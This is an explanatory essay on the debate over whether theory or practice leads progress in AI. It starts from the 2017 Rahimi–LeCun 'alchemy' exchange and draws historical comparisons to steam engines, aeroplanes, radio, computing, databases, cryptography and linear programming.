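# Theory and application in the progress of AI, and when theory must come before deployment

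## What is the dispute about theory and application in AI?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much theory their field needs and when it needs it. Theory here means general knowledge that explains or predicts how a system behaves. An application is a method or device that works in practice, whether or not anyone can explain why. Most current AI comes from machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and much of machine learning works better than anyone can explain. Part of the disagreement is historical, about whether advances in computing and AI grew out of theoretical understanding or whether people built things first and explained them afterwards. The rest is normative, about whether anyone should deploy a system capable of serious harm (put it to use where its failures have real consequences)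 before a theory of its behaviour exists.

### The "alchemy" exchange

Both parts surfaced in a public argument in December 2017. Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won the test-of-time award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Their 2007 paper gave a way to approximate, with little computation, an older family of methods whose mathematics researchers understood well. Rahimi used the acceptance speech to complain that machine learning had since become alchemy.

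Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because researchers adopted and passed on techniques without knowing why one attempt had worked and another had not. He did not mean that the field had failed. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports him saying that alchemists discovered metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, though they also believed that they could turn base metals into gold. He thought the lack of understanding mattered more in some uses than in others. "If you're building photo-sharing services, alchemy is fine," he wrote in a passage that Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes, but he wanted systems that govern health care or public debate to rest on "rigorous, reliable, verifiable knowledge".

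Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook and a pioneer of neural networks, answered the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineering artefacts had "almost always" come before the theory of them, and gave examples from the telescope to the computer. This happens, he said, because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He also thought the attitude behind the speech was dangerous because, in his account, a taste for provable methods had once led the field to drop neural networks for over ten years. He compared staying with methods that theory can handle, while others work better, to searching for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. LeCun did not oppose theory. He pointed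 to the workshops he had organised for mathematicians, and told Rahimi to work on the theory himself if he missed it.

Rahimi softened his position within hours. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he wrote that the problem was teaching more than theory, because newcomers saw whole models working but never the small building blocks. He wanted "simple experiments and simple theorems". LeCun liked simple theorems but doubted that neural networks would yield many. He pointed out that physicists have no exact general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity either.

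A few days later, Recht (2017) explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that by rigour the two prizewinners chiefly meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted researchers to run controlled experiments, as physicists do, instead of trying things until a score goes up. They were asking for more justification, but did not want the field to invent more slowly. The two sides therefore disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. Yiran Chen of Duke University, whom Synced also quotes, thought their positions were compatible, since Rahimi was saying that explanations were missing and LeCun was saying that methods can solve problems without them.

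*Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a post by the Harvard theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, was another reply to LeCun's street light analogy. Barak conceded the point about practice. He cited Jack Edmonds, who defined a standard test of whether an algorithm is efficient and warned in the same paper against letting any rigid criterion hold back useful algorithms. But Barak argued that someone who wants to understand the terrain, and not just find the keys, can sensibly start where the light is best and work outwards. He compared machine learning to cryptography before Claude Shannon and before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. When he teaches cryptography, he likens that early craft to alchemy. His defence succeeds only if findings from simple cases carry over to complicated ones, which nobody can know in advance.

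### Progress and use

The participants in 2017 moved back and forth between two questions that need different evidence. The first is what drives progress, which concerns the order of discovery, and LeCun's list of inventions is evidence on it. The second is what people need to know before they rely on a system, which concerns risk. Even if every item on the list is correct, it does not follow that the early users of those inventions, or bystanders, were safe. Likewise, someone can believe that trial and error is the quickest route to a good diagnostic program and still want more than a record of past successes before a hospital depends on it.

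Some listeners took the speech to be mainly about use. RBC Borealis (2017), a bank's AI research institute, took its message to be that large-scale deployment of these methods requires a better understanding of them. But Rahimi, who named the areas that worried him, never said how much understanding would be enough for them or who should judge. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told Communications of the ACM that AI has some theories of what intelligence is and of how to design intelligent systems, but no theory of how such a system can operate successfully in a dangerous and open world. Progress on design would not automatically produce such a theory.

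The argument was still going in 2024, when the machine-learning researcher Zico Kolter gave a NeurIPS workshop keynote titled *Is this really science? A lukewarm defense of alchemy*. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) presents a stronger version of LeCun's view. It argues that in systems as complex as large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, practice necessarily comes before theory and may stay ahead for good. Its main evidence is that between Shannon's information theory of 1948 and 2020, no theory predicted that training a program to guess the next word would produce reasoning and conversation. This is good evidence that theory lagged behind practice, but much weaker evidence that it had to. On the other side, Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that a theory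 of deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, is already taking shape, partly through Barak's method of solving simplified networks first. But they grant that practitioners still find their methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little role in daily work.

### How a neural network learns

Developers understand much, but not all, of how neural networks work. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, explain these networks through an imaginary bank program, SmartCredit, that turns facts about a loan applicant into a credit score. The facts enter as a long list of numbers. Simple units called neurons are arranged in layers, and each neuron combines the numbers it receives from the previous layer and passes the result on. Every connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one neuron affects the next. SmartCredit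 has ten layers of 128 neurons, and therefore about 150,000 connections, and its last layer produces the score. With different weights, the same structure might guess a person's favourite films.

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. The developers take millions of old cases, each with the score that a human assessor gave, and measure how far the network's answers fall from those scores. This measure of error is the loss. Training lowers it by gradient descent: the computer works out, for each weight, how a slight change would raise or lower the loss, and then shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. In symbols,

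θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

where θ stands for all the weights, t counts the steps, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient (the list of slopes, one for each weight) and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Training repeats this many times over.

The bank wants a low loss on old cases only as a means to sensible scores for new applicants. Generalisation is how well a trained model performs on data outside its training set. Developers estimate it by holding some cases back from training and testing the network on them afterwards. A network that does well on the training cases but badly on the held-back ones has overfitted. A good test result for SmartCredit would show only that its scores match past assessors' judgements of people like past applicants, and the bank might want to know more than that.

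Simon and colleagues stress that the obstacle to a theory is complexity and not secrecy, because the equation of training is known and a researcher can record each weight at each step. Astronomers have no exact formula for three bodies under gravity, which is LeCun's comparison, but they can compute an orbit step by step long before the planet follows it. Computing a neural network's equation step by step is the same as training the network, so it can't predict the result in advance.

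Recht describes some practical effects of this ignorance. In cases he and Rahimi had collected, changing the order in which software added up numbers led gradient descent to a dramatically different solution. A method that lowers the training loss faster can do worse on new data, because practitioners have adjusted their models to suit the usual methods. He withdrew one of the speech's examples, in which a change in rounding had wrecked a training run, after a colleague traced the failure to an ordinary software bug.

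### What counts as a theory

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, remarks in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that the usefulness of a theory of deep learning will depend heavily on its form. In 2017, LeCun talked past Rahimi and Recht largely because they had different forms in mind. LeCun answered a demand for proofs, but Recht says that he and Rahimi had mostly wanted experiments. Three forms of theory matter in what follows.

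A guarantee is a mathematical theorem that a property holds whenever stated assumptions hold. For example, a reader can be certain of finding any name in an alphabetical list of a million within twenty look-ups by checking the middle name, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating. The theorem assumes that the list is in order, so it no longer applies if a few names are out of place.

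An empirical law is a measured regularity that predicts new cases without explaining them. For example, a kitchen spring scale relies on Hooke's law, by which doubling the load doubles the stretch. People could use the law long before anyone knew about the forces between atoms, and it fails if the load is too great. Deep learning has scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, its training data and the computation used. These are power laws such as L = a/Cᵇ, where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and a and b are measured constants. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation would cut the loss by about 11 per cent. Simon and colleagues say that nobody yet knows why the loss follows such a curve or what determines the exponent.

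A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts and processes inside a system that produce its behaviour. For example, a key opens a door lock because its notches lift each pin to exactly the height at which the cylinder can turn. Someone who knows this can tell which other keys will fit and how a worn pin will cause trouble. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the internal parts of trained neural networks to find explanations of this kind. SmartCredit's bank has no such explanation for the applicant's score of 550. It can show her every number in the calculation but cannot tell her what counted against her.

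One puzzle in training involves all three. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, L = ½λθ², where λ measures the curvature, the slope is λθ, so each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies θ by (1 − ηλ). If λ is below 2/η, θ is guaranteed to approach the minimum. Above 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. Real networks do not have bowl-shaped losses, but Simon and colleagues report that when researchers trained them by gradient descent on the full data set, the sharpest curvature typically climbed to about 2/η and stayed there without training diverging. This was an empirical law with no explanation until later work supplied much of one, showing that the overshooting itself pushes the weights towards regions of lower curvature. There is still no quantitative explanation of why the curvature climbs in the first place in realistic networks.

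These forms of theory are not interchangeable for decisions about use. A scaling law predicts an average over many cases, and a model with an excellent average can still fail badly in a particular one. Simon and colleagues say that the theory they see emerging favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. Average-case predictions may be just what a developer needs to plan the next model, but a hospital or a regulator will often care more about the worst case.

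### Older models of science and technology

Historians and economists debated a version of this question well before machine learning. The debate usually starts from *Science The Endless Frontier*, a report to the US president by Vannevar Bush (1945), who had directed American wartime research. In a passage reprinted by Quality Digest, Bush held that new products and processes are "founded on new principles" which scientific research must first develop. He is credited with the linear model, in which basic research leads to applied research and development, and then to production. That credit is doubtful, and the history *The Linear Model of Innovation* calls the model's precise source nebulous. LeCun's list contradicts the model's assumption that theory comes first.

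Few specialists now defend the linear model of innovation. Kline and Rosenberg wrote in *An Overview of Innovation* (1986) that models of innovation as a smooth linear process "badly misspecify" the causes at work. In their alternative, as the encyclopaedia article *Chain-linked model* describes it, innovation begins with an unmet market need and runs through design, redesign, production and sales, with feedback between all the stages. People draw on existing knowledge throughout and commission new research when that knowledge is insufficient. In 1991 Nathan Rosenberg wrote, in a passage that Cafe Hayek (2022) reproduces, that "everyone knows" the linear model is dead. This does not settle the dispute in LeCun's favour, however. In the chain-linked model science is available at every stage, and there may be no single answer to whether science or application came first for a given invention.

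Donald Stokes, a political scientist, challenged a different assumption. He explains in *Completing the Bush Model* that Bush treated the search for understanding and the search for usefulness as rivals, so that applied work would drive out pure work wherever the two mixed. Stokes instead treated whether research aims at fundamental understanding and whether it aims at use as separate questions, in a scheme best known from his book *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997). Niels Bohr's work on the atom aimed only at understanding, Thomas Edison's inventions aimed only at use, and Louis Pasteur's studies of fermentation and disease aimed at both. The remaining quadrant holds work that aims at neither. Much of the benchmark-chasing that Recht complained of belongs in Edison's quadrant, while the experiments he asked for would belong in Pasteur's.

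The economic historian Joel Mokyr treated the matter as one of degree. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) he called the knowledge of nature that underlies a technique its epistemic base. This base can be very narrow, no more than the knowledge that the technique works, and people can still use the technique profitably. But they will find it hard to improve, repair or adapt to new conditions, and they will waste effort on things that cannot be done because they cannot rule them out. Making gold from other metals was one of his examples.

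## Did steam engines, aeroplanes and radio come before their theories?

In LeCun's list of inventions, the steam engine came before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics and radio before information theory. The dates mostly support this order. But each invention also drew on other knowledge, some of it highly theoretical, which the list leaves out.

### Steam

LeCun wrote that complaining about the missing theory of machine learning is like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz. Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger, built the first practical piston steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Watt patented a much more fuel-efficient design in 1769. Sadi Carnot did not publish the first general theory of heat engines until 1824, and Rudolf Clausius put the main laws of thermodynamics into consistent form in 1850. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*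 describes this as perhaps the best example of deep theory emerging from practical tinkering.

Newcomen's engine, however, relied on air pressure rather than high-pressure steam. Steam filled a cylinder as the piston rose, and a jet of cold water then condensed it. This left a partial vacuum under the piston, so the air outside pushed the piston down, and a rocking beam turned that stroke into a pull on the pump rods.

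Natural philosophers had shown only in the previous century that air exerts this pressure. In 1643 Evangelista Torricelli showed that the weight of the air can hold up a column of mercury about 76 centimetres high. In the 1650s Otto von Guericke, the mayor of Magdeburg, pumped the air out of a cylinder and let the atmosphere force a piston into it against the pull of a team of men. Denis Papin, who had worked with the physicists Christiaan Huygens and Robert Boyle, built a small model in 1690 in which condensing steam replaced the pump. Historians disagree about whether Newcomen knew of Papin's model, so the science may have influenced him only indirectly, but the principle was in print long before his engine ran.

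The same physics gives the force on the piston:

F = (p_air − p_cyl) × A,

where p_air is the pressure of the atmosphere, p_cyl the pressure left in the cylinder and A the area of the piston. With a perfect vacuum, a piston half a metre across would pull with a force equal to the weight of about two tonnes. Newcomen's vacuum was far from perfect, but anyone who knew the air's pressure could estimate how wide a cylinder a mine would need.

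Understanding air pressure did not show engine builders how to save fuel, and Newcomen's engines turned about one per cent or less of the heat in their coal into work. While repairing a model engine at the University of Glasgow in the 1760s, Watt worked out that much of the steam was being used to reheat the cylinder, which a jet of cold water chilled at every stroke. He made the steam condense in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. His friend Joseph Black had recently discovered latent heat, the heat that water absorbs as it turns to steam without getting any hotter. Watt later denied that Black's theory had suggested the invention, though he credited Black with teaching him how to reason and experiment.

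Carnot's contribution was a limit. In its modern form, it says that no engine working between a hot source and a cold sink can turn more than a fraction

η = 1 − T_cold/T_hot

of the heat it takes in into work, where both temperatures count from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 1 − 313/373, or about 16 per cent. This is a guarantee, and trial and error could not have supplied it, because a century of failing to beat some figure does not show that nobody ever will. The limit also affected what engineers built next. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory when he designed his high-compression engine in the 1890s. Thermodynamics came after the steam engine but before the diesel engine.

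### Flight

The aeroplane is probably LeCun's best case of the three, although the Wright brothers did not work by guesswork. Their gliders of 1900 and 1901 produced much less lift than they had calculated from the standard formula,

L = k × S × V² × C,

where S is the area of the wing, V the airspeed, C a coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k a constant for air pressure. Engineers had used a value of 0.005 for k, in pounds, feet and miles per hour, since the eighteenth century. The Wrights concluded from their own measurements that it should be about 0.0033, which cut the predicted lift by a third.

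They also doubted the published values of C, so in late 1901 they built a wooden wind tunnel about six feet long. In it they tested up to 200 small model wings of different curvatures, outlines and proportions, using home-made balances to measure lift and drag at a range of angles. The glider they designed from the results flew well in 1902. They also used the results to design propellers, which they treated as wings moving in a spiral. They made their first powered flights in December 1903.

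The tables amounted to an empirical law. The Wrights could use them to predict what a new wing would do, but not to explain why air holds a wing up. The equations of fluid motion had existed since the first half of the nineteenth century, and Quanta Magazine points out that people had by then been building and refining ships for millennia. The equations did not help the Wrights much, because nobody could solve them for a real wing. The simplified versions that mathematicians could solve led to the absurd conclusion that a body moving steadily through a fluid meets no resistance.

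Martin Kutta, a German mathematician, published a calculation of the lift on a curved wing in 1902, a year before the powered flights, but it played no part in the Wrights' work. Nikolai Joukowski in Moscow gave the general result in 1906. For each metre of a long wing, the lift is

L = ρ × V × Γ,

where ρ is the density of the air and Γ, the circulation, measures how much faster the air moves over the wing than under it. To find Γ, Kutta and Joukowski assumed that air leaves the sharp rear edge smoothly. For a thin, flat wing at a small angle α, the lift coefficient (in the modern convention) then comes to about 2π sin α, or 0.55 at five degrees. Wing shape and angle thus led to lift by calculation, with no tunnel.

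This theory still left out drag. Ludwig Prandtl had found what was missing in 1904, when he proposed that friction matters mainly in a thin layer of air next to the surface, called the boundary layer. The simplified equations work well outside that layer. Air within it loses speed and can break away from the wing, which explains why a wing tilted too steeply suddenly loses lift. By the end of the First World War, Prandtl could also calculate how much more drag a short wing has than a long one, which the Wrights had only been able to measure.

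### Radio

The theory that radio waves exist came before radio. Information theory, which concerns how much information a channel can carry, followed radio by about half a century, as LeCun said. Claude Shannon published it in 1948.

James Clerk Maxwell, a Scottish physicist, combined the laws of electricity and magnetism into a single theory, which he published in 1865. According to his equations, electric and magnetic fields could travel together through empty space as a wave, at a speed

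c = 1/√(μ₀ε₀),

where μ₀ and ε₀ are constants that physicists can obtain from laboratory measurements on currents and charges. The answer came within about two per cent of the measured speed of light. Maxwell concluded that light was such a wave, and nothing in the theory ruled out much longer waves of the same kind.

Heinrich Hertz produced those longer waves in Karlsruhe in the late 1880s. He made sparks jump a gap in one circuit and watched for tiny sparks across a gap in a loop of wire some distance away. He reflected the waves from a metal sheet to create a pattern of strong and weak spots in the room, and worked out the wavelength from their spacing. Guglielmo Marconi began with apparatus of Hertz's type in the mid-1890s and extended its range from a room to kilometres, largely by trial and error with aerials and earth connections. He probably would not have stumbled on radio without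 Hertz's work, and Hertz would probably not have looked for such faint sparks if Maxwell's theory had not predicted the waves.

Later, radio practice got ahead of theory. Physicists expected radio waves to travel in straight lines into space instead of following the curve of the Earth. Marconi tried to signal across the Atlantic anyway, and reported success in December 1901. Within a year, Arthur Kennelly and Oliver Heaviside had suggested that the theory was missing an electrically conducting layer high in the atmosphere, which reflects the waves back down. Experiments did not confirm this until the 1920s, so an engineer who waited for a complete theory would have waited a long time.

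### The order depends on the theory

LeCun's pairings are accurate but selective. Theory comes first if we pair the steam engine with the physics of air pressure, or radio with electromagnetism. These earlier theories identified effects that inventors could use. Carnot's and Shannon's later theories set limits on whole classes of machines, and people have little reason to look for such limits before the machines exist. This fits LeCun's explanation that theorists take up complicated things once they matter in practice. It doesn't support the stronger idea that inventors can do without theory, since Newcomen and Marconi both worked in fields where others had already found the main physical effect.

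The Wrights had no adequate theory of lift, but they made careful measurements because the figures they inherited had proved unreliable. They therefore fit neither pattern neatly. Their approach was closer to what Recht and Rahimi asked for in 2017 than to the practice the two criticized as alchemy.

### Counting the contributions

Three inventions can be chosen to suit an argument, so a more systematic study is useful. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, reports one that the US Department of Defense ran in the 1960s. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 recent weapons and pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, sea mines, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. They looked for knowledge that each system used and its predecessor had not, then traced it through documents and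 interviews to the people who had produced it. Their unit of analysis was the "event", a new idea together with the work that first tested it.

The teams documented 710 events and classed 91 per cent as technology and 9 per cent as science. They traced fewer than 16 per cent of the technology events to science done since 1935. The rest applied nineteenth-century theory, came from empirical research, or were inventions that needed no scientific explanation. Of all the events, 61 per cent were meant to meet the needs of a specific system.

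In 1968 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, published what amounted to a reply to the Defense Department's study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* followed five innovations back to their origins: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a technique for trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas. The researchers sorted the events in these histories into nonmission research, done for the sake of knowledge; mission-oriented research, done with an application in mind; and development. About 70 per cent of the events were nonmission research, and all five innovations originated in it. The history of ferrites, for example, began with crystal chemistry in 1895 and led to their first commercial use in computers, as memory, in the early 1950s.

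The two studies differ partly because they looked back over different periods. The Hindsight teams usually stopped at about 1945, or at 1935 for some of the science, whereas the TRACES researchers went back as far as the 1850s. In TRACES, about 70 per cent of the nonmission events had happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones. By a rough calculation, if the researchers had ignored everything that early, nonmission research's share of their events would have fallen from 70 per cent to about half, which is still far above Hindsight's 9 per cent.

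Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how each study classified research. TRACES sorted it by motive, while Hindsight mostly sorted it by content and purpose. A chemist's work on a new material, done out of curiosity, could count as nonmission research in TRACES and as technology in Hindsight. Hindsight also classed theoretical analysis as technology if a design required it. By that rule, the Wrights' wind-tunnel tests would be technology, and so would some of the aerodynamic theory that later replaced them.

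The results also depended on which cases each study chose and when it stopped counting. The Hindsight teams compared each weapon with an earlier one that did much the same job, so they didn't count any science the two had in common. Maxwell's theory would not count towards a better military radio, for example, because the old radio had used it too. The teams also counted events that happened after development of the new system had begun, which made up about 60 per cent of the total for the Minuteman II missile. TRACES dealt with new kinds of product and stopped at the point of innovation, which left out most of the later engineering.

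Both designs are defensible, but Hindsight is more useful for learning what it takes to improve an existing machine, and TRACES for learning where new kinds of machine come from. Hindsight also treated every event within a system as equally valuable, on the ground that a transistor is of little use in a missile if the parts around it are still large and unreliable. That is reasonable when designing a missile, but it hides how much later work a single discovery can make possible.

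The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering did not present its result as evidence against theory. It thought it unlikely that people ignorant of wave mechanics could have invented the transistor, or that anyone could have invented radio without the work of Maxwell and Hertz. It also suggested that basic science contributes largely through education, since engineers learn Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations as students and then use them without tracing them to a source. Information theory, which came after radio but before the missiles, appears among the four groups of scientific work on which the largest number of the weapons relied.

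### Patents and papers

In *The Dual Frontier* (Science, 2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used citations to link 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles, rather than relying on hand-picked cases. A patent that cites an article directly is one step from science, a patent that cites that patent is two steps away, and so on. They found that 61 per cent of patents connect back to at least one article, and 80 per cent of articles with any citations connect forward to a patent. The connection typically took two to four steps. Patents and articles that were directly linked also had more influence within their own domains than others did.

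These figures suggest that inventors do use science, but that not every invention applies a recent discovery. Nearly two in five patents had no link to an article. The links are weak evidence that an invention depended on the research, because a patent's citations mainly show what is legally new about the invention. They can include articles the inventor never used and omit theory that every engineer takes for granted. Even a distant theory can matter a great deal. For example, satellite positioning would drift by about seven miles a day if it didn't account for general relativity, according to Quanta Magazine.

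*Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger, 2024) uses the same measure of distance to estimate how much reliance on science adds to a patent's private value. Patents closer to science tend to be worth more. But research of this kind measures closeness to published articles, and an article may contain a theorem, a table of measurements or just a recipe that worked. This is a serious limitation for AI, because many of the field's most useful recipes first appeared in research papers. A patent that cites one of those papers would count as close to science even if nobody could explain why the recipe worked.

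## Which came first in computing, the theory or the working system?

LeCun ended his list of inventions that preceded their theories with the computer, which he placed before computer science. Computer science did come later as a university subject. *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how its founders pieced together their first courses from craft knowledge that had developed around the machines, such as how to write compilers (software that translates a programming language into machine instructions). But Alan Turing had published the best-known part of the subject's theory in 1936, years before anyone built an electronic computer.

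### Turing and the stored program

Turing, a British mathematician, wanted to know whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement of formal logic has a proof. He first had to define a mechanical procedure. He imagined a machine with a finite number of internal states and a paper tape divided into squares. At each step, the machine reads the symbol on one square. That symbol and the machine's current state determine what it writes, which way the tape moves and which state comes next. Turing showed that one such machine, the universal machine, could imitate any other by reading a description of it from the tape.

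He used these machines to prove a limit that faster hardware cannot remove. In its modern form, the limit is that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. If someone had such a checker, they could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of the result. The checker would therefore be wrong about that program.

The universal machine also resembles a modern computer, which keeps its program in memory alongside its data. Historians disagree about whether engineers got this design from Turing. A team at the University of Pennsylvania designed and built ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer, between 1943 and 1945. In the spring of 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann, who was working with the team, drafted a plan for its successor, EDVAC, which would store instructions and data as numbers in one large memory.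 Copies of this "First Draft" circulated widely and inspired the first generation of modern computers.

The logician Martin Davis credited Turing with the stored-program concept. HuffPost's *What Apple and Microsoft Owe to Turing* agrees, citing remarks from 1946 and 1949 in which von Neumann praised Turing's proof that a single machine can be universal. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* describes the British and American projects of 1945 as attempts to build a universal Turing machine in hardware. Moshe Vardi disagreed in Communications of the ACM's *Who Begat Computing* (2013). He called the claim that Turing invented the stored-program computer "simply ahistorical", though he accepted that ideas from logic had influenced von Neumann.

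In 2020 Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley reported in Communications of the ACM that Priestley had found the text of three lectures von Neumann wrote in 1945, probably in the summer or autumn. The lectures show that he understood Turing's universal machine very well and called the idea "simple and neat". But he used it to explain what machines can compute in principle, and warned that the comparison with a real computer fails because "one cannot wait for the machine to go all eternity for his answer". He gave more than twice as much space to a notation for networks of idealised neurons, which he also used in the First Draft to describe circuits. Turing's machine appears neither in the First Draft nor in von Neumann's other detailed design papers of 1945 and 1946. Calvin Mooers, who was working on a computer for the US Navy, heard von Neumann go over Turing's work that October. Mooers ordered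 a copy of Turing's paper but left no record of reading it.

This doesn't prove that Turing had no influence. Von Neumann probably wrote the lectures after the First Draft, and a logician can absorb an idea without citing it. Edgar Daylight objected that a yes-or-no answer is too simple, since people cannot put everything they know into writing. The better evidence against Turing's influence is that groups at Harvard, Bell Labs and Pennsylvania had started building computers knowing nothing of his paper. Haigh and Priestley also found no important feature of EDVAC that von Neumann could have got only from Turing. The theory came first, but the engineers could probably have built their computers without it.

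### Relational databases

In databases, by contrast, the theory supplied the design. The large databases of the late 1960s stored linked records, and a programmer who wanted a customer's orders had to write a program that followed the links. If someone reorganised the storage, the program could stop working. In 1970 Edgar Codd, a mathematician at IBM, proposed treating the data as mathematical relations, which in practice means tables. Users would say which rows they wanted, and the software would work out how to find them. Many database engineers doubted that software could choose a route to the data as well as a skilled programmer could.

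IBM researchers in San Jose began building System R in the mid-1970s to find out. Codd's mathematics gave them rules for rewriting a request without changing the answer. Suppose a firm has 10,000 customers, 100 of them in Oslo, and a million orders. One rule says

σ(C ⋈ O) = σ(C) ⋈ O,

where C is the customer table, O the order table, ⋈ matches each customer with their orders, and σ keeps only the customers in Oslo. The left side builds a million matched rows and then discards most of them. The right side picks out the 100 customers first and, if they order as often as the rest, builds only about 10,000.

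The rule guarantees that both sides give the same rows, but it does not determine which is quicker on a particular machine. To choose between plans, Patricia Selinger and her colleagues wrote an optimiser that used statistics about the tables to estimate how much work each plan would take. Where they had no statistics, they guessed. They assumed, for example, that one row in three would satisfy a "greater than" condition, and admitted that the number had no special significance. Codd's theory described what to build, but only a working system could show that it would be fast enough. System R worked well enough to prove the doubters wrong, and by the early 1980s companies were selling relational databases.

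### Public-key cryptography

Cryptography had an even longer gap between theory and use. People who wanted to exchange secret messages traditionally had to share a key beforehand, perhaps by courier. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman showed how two people could agree on a key in public. The two start with a large prime number p and a base g, which anyone may know. One picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. The other picks b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power and takes the remainder again, which gives both of them gᵃᵇ mod p. If p is 23, g is 5 and the secrets are 6 and 15, they send each other 8 and 19, and both get 2. With a well-chosen prime hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to find the shared number from the public ones in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

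Diffie and Hellman also described a system in which anyone could encrypt a message with a published key but only the key's owner could read it. They had no good example of one. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found one, RSA, in 1977. A few years earlier at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, James Ellis had argued that such a system was possible and Clifford Cocks had then found one, but the agency kept their work secret until 1997. Most people did not use public-key cryptography until web browsers adopted it in the mid-1990s, almost two decades after RSA.

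Trial and error is a poor guide in cryptography, because a message that arrives intact looks the same whether or not someone else has read it. Theory, however, gives only a partial guarantee. A theorem shows that the owner of an RSA key can always recover the message, but its secrecy depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, which nobody has proved. In 1977 a column in Scientific American challenged readers to factor a 129-digit number and suggested that it would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers did it in 1994, in about eight months. Engineers now choose key lengths largely from the record of such attempts. Cryptographers have also published proofs that whole systems are secure if factoring or a similar problem is hard, though some of those proofs later failed.

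### The simplex method

The simplex method solves linear programming problems, which involve making the best use of limited resources when the goal and the limits are all weighted sums. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize* (2025) gives the example of a company that makes a armoires, b beds and c chairs and wants to maximise a profit of 3a + 2b + c. It can make at most 50 items, including at most 20 armoires and 24 chairs. These limits define a solid shape with flat faces, and one of its corners is always a best plan. The simplex method starts at a corner and moves along an edge to a better one until no neighbouring corner is better. Here it can start with making nothing, move to 20 armoires for a profit of 60, and then move to 20 armoires and 30 beds for a profit of 120.

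George Dantzig, an adviser to the US Air Force, thought of this method in the summer of 1947 but rejected it. He recalls in *Origins of the Simplex Method* (1987) that wandering around the outside of the shape seemed bound to be inefficient. He then pictured the problem in a different geometry, which suggested an algorithm with few choices at each step, and he guessed that a problem with m equations would take about m steps. He later noticed that this promising algorithm was the one he had rejected. According to *Tales of Statisticians*, the first large test had 9 equations and 77 unknowns and took 120 man-days on calculating machines. Fourer (2021), in *How Linear Programming Became Practical*, argues that the earliest versions were computationally impractical and that a later "revised" method made modern solvers possible.

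Dantzig's guess held up remarkably well. In practice the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. But this was an empirical law, and in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty showed that it had exceptions. They took a cube in d dimensions and squashed it slightly:

maximise x_d, subject to 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and εx_(j−1) ≤ x_j ≤ 1 − εx_(j−1) for j = 2, …, d,

where ε is a constant between 0 and ½. With two variables and ε = ¼, the corners have heights of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and a badly chosen path climbs through all four. In d dimensions there are 2ᵈ corners, and some versions of the method visit every one. At a million steps a second, 50 variables would take about 36 years.

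Methods with better guarantees did not always work better. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method always solves linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But Spielman and Teng point out in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (2001) that it has never competed with the simplex method in practice. Anyone choosing by worst-case theory alone in 1980 would have replaced a fast method with a slow one. Narendra Karmarkar's interior-point method of 1984 had the same kind of guarantee and did compete with the simplex method.

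Spielman and Teng suspected that the bad cases were fragile. Earlier researchers had calculated the method's average time on random problems, but real problems have structure that random ones lack. Spielman and Teng instead let an adversary choose the worst problem and then added a little random noise to its numbers. The smoothed complexity is

max over x of E[T(x + σ‖x‖g)],

where x is the adversary's problem, ‖x‖ measures the size of its numbers, g is random noise, σ sets the amount of noise, T is the running time and E means the average over the noise. With no noise this is the worst case, and with enough noise it becomes the average over random problems. They proved that for one version of the simplex method it is polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/σ.

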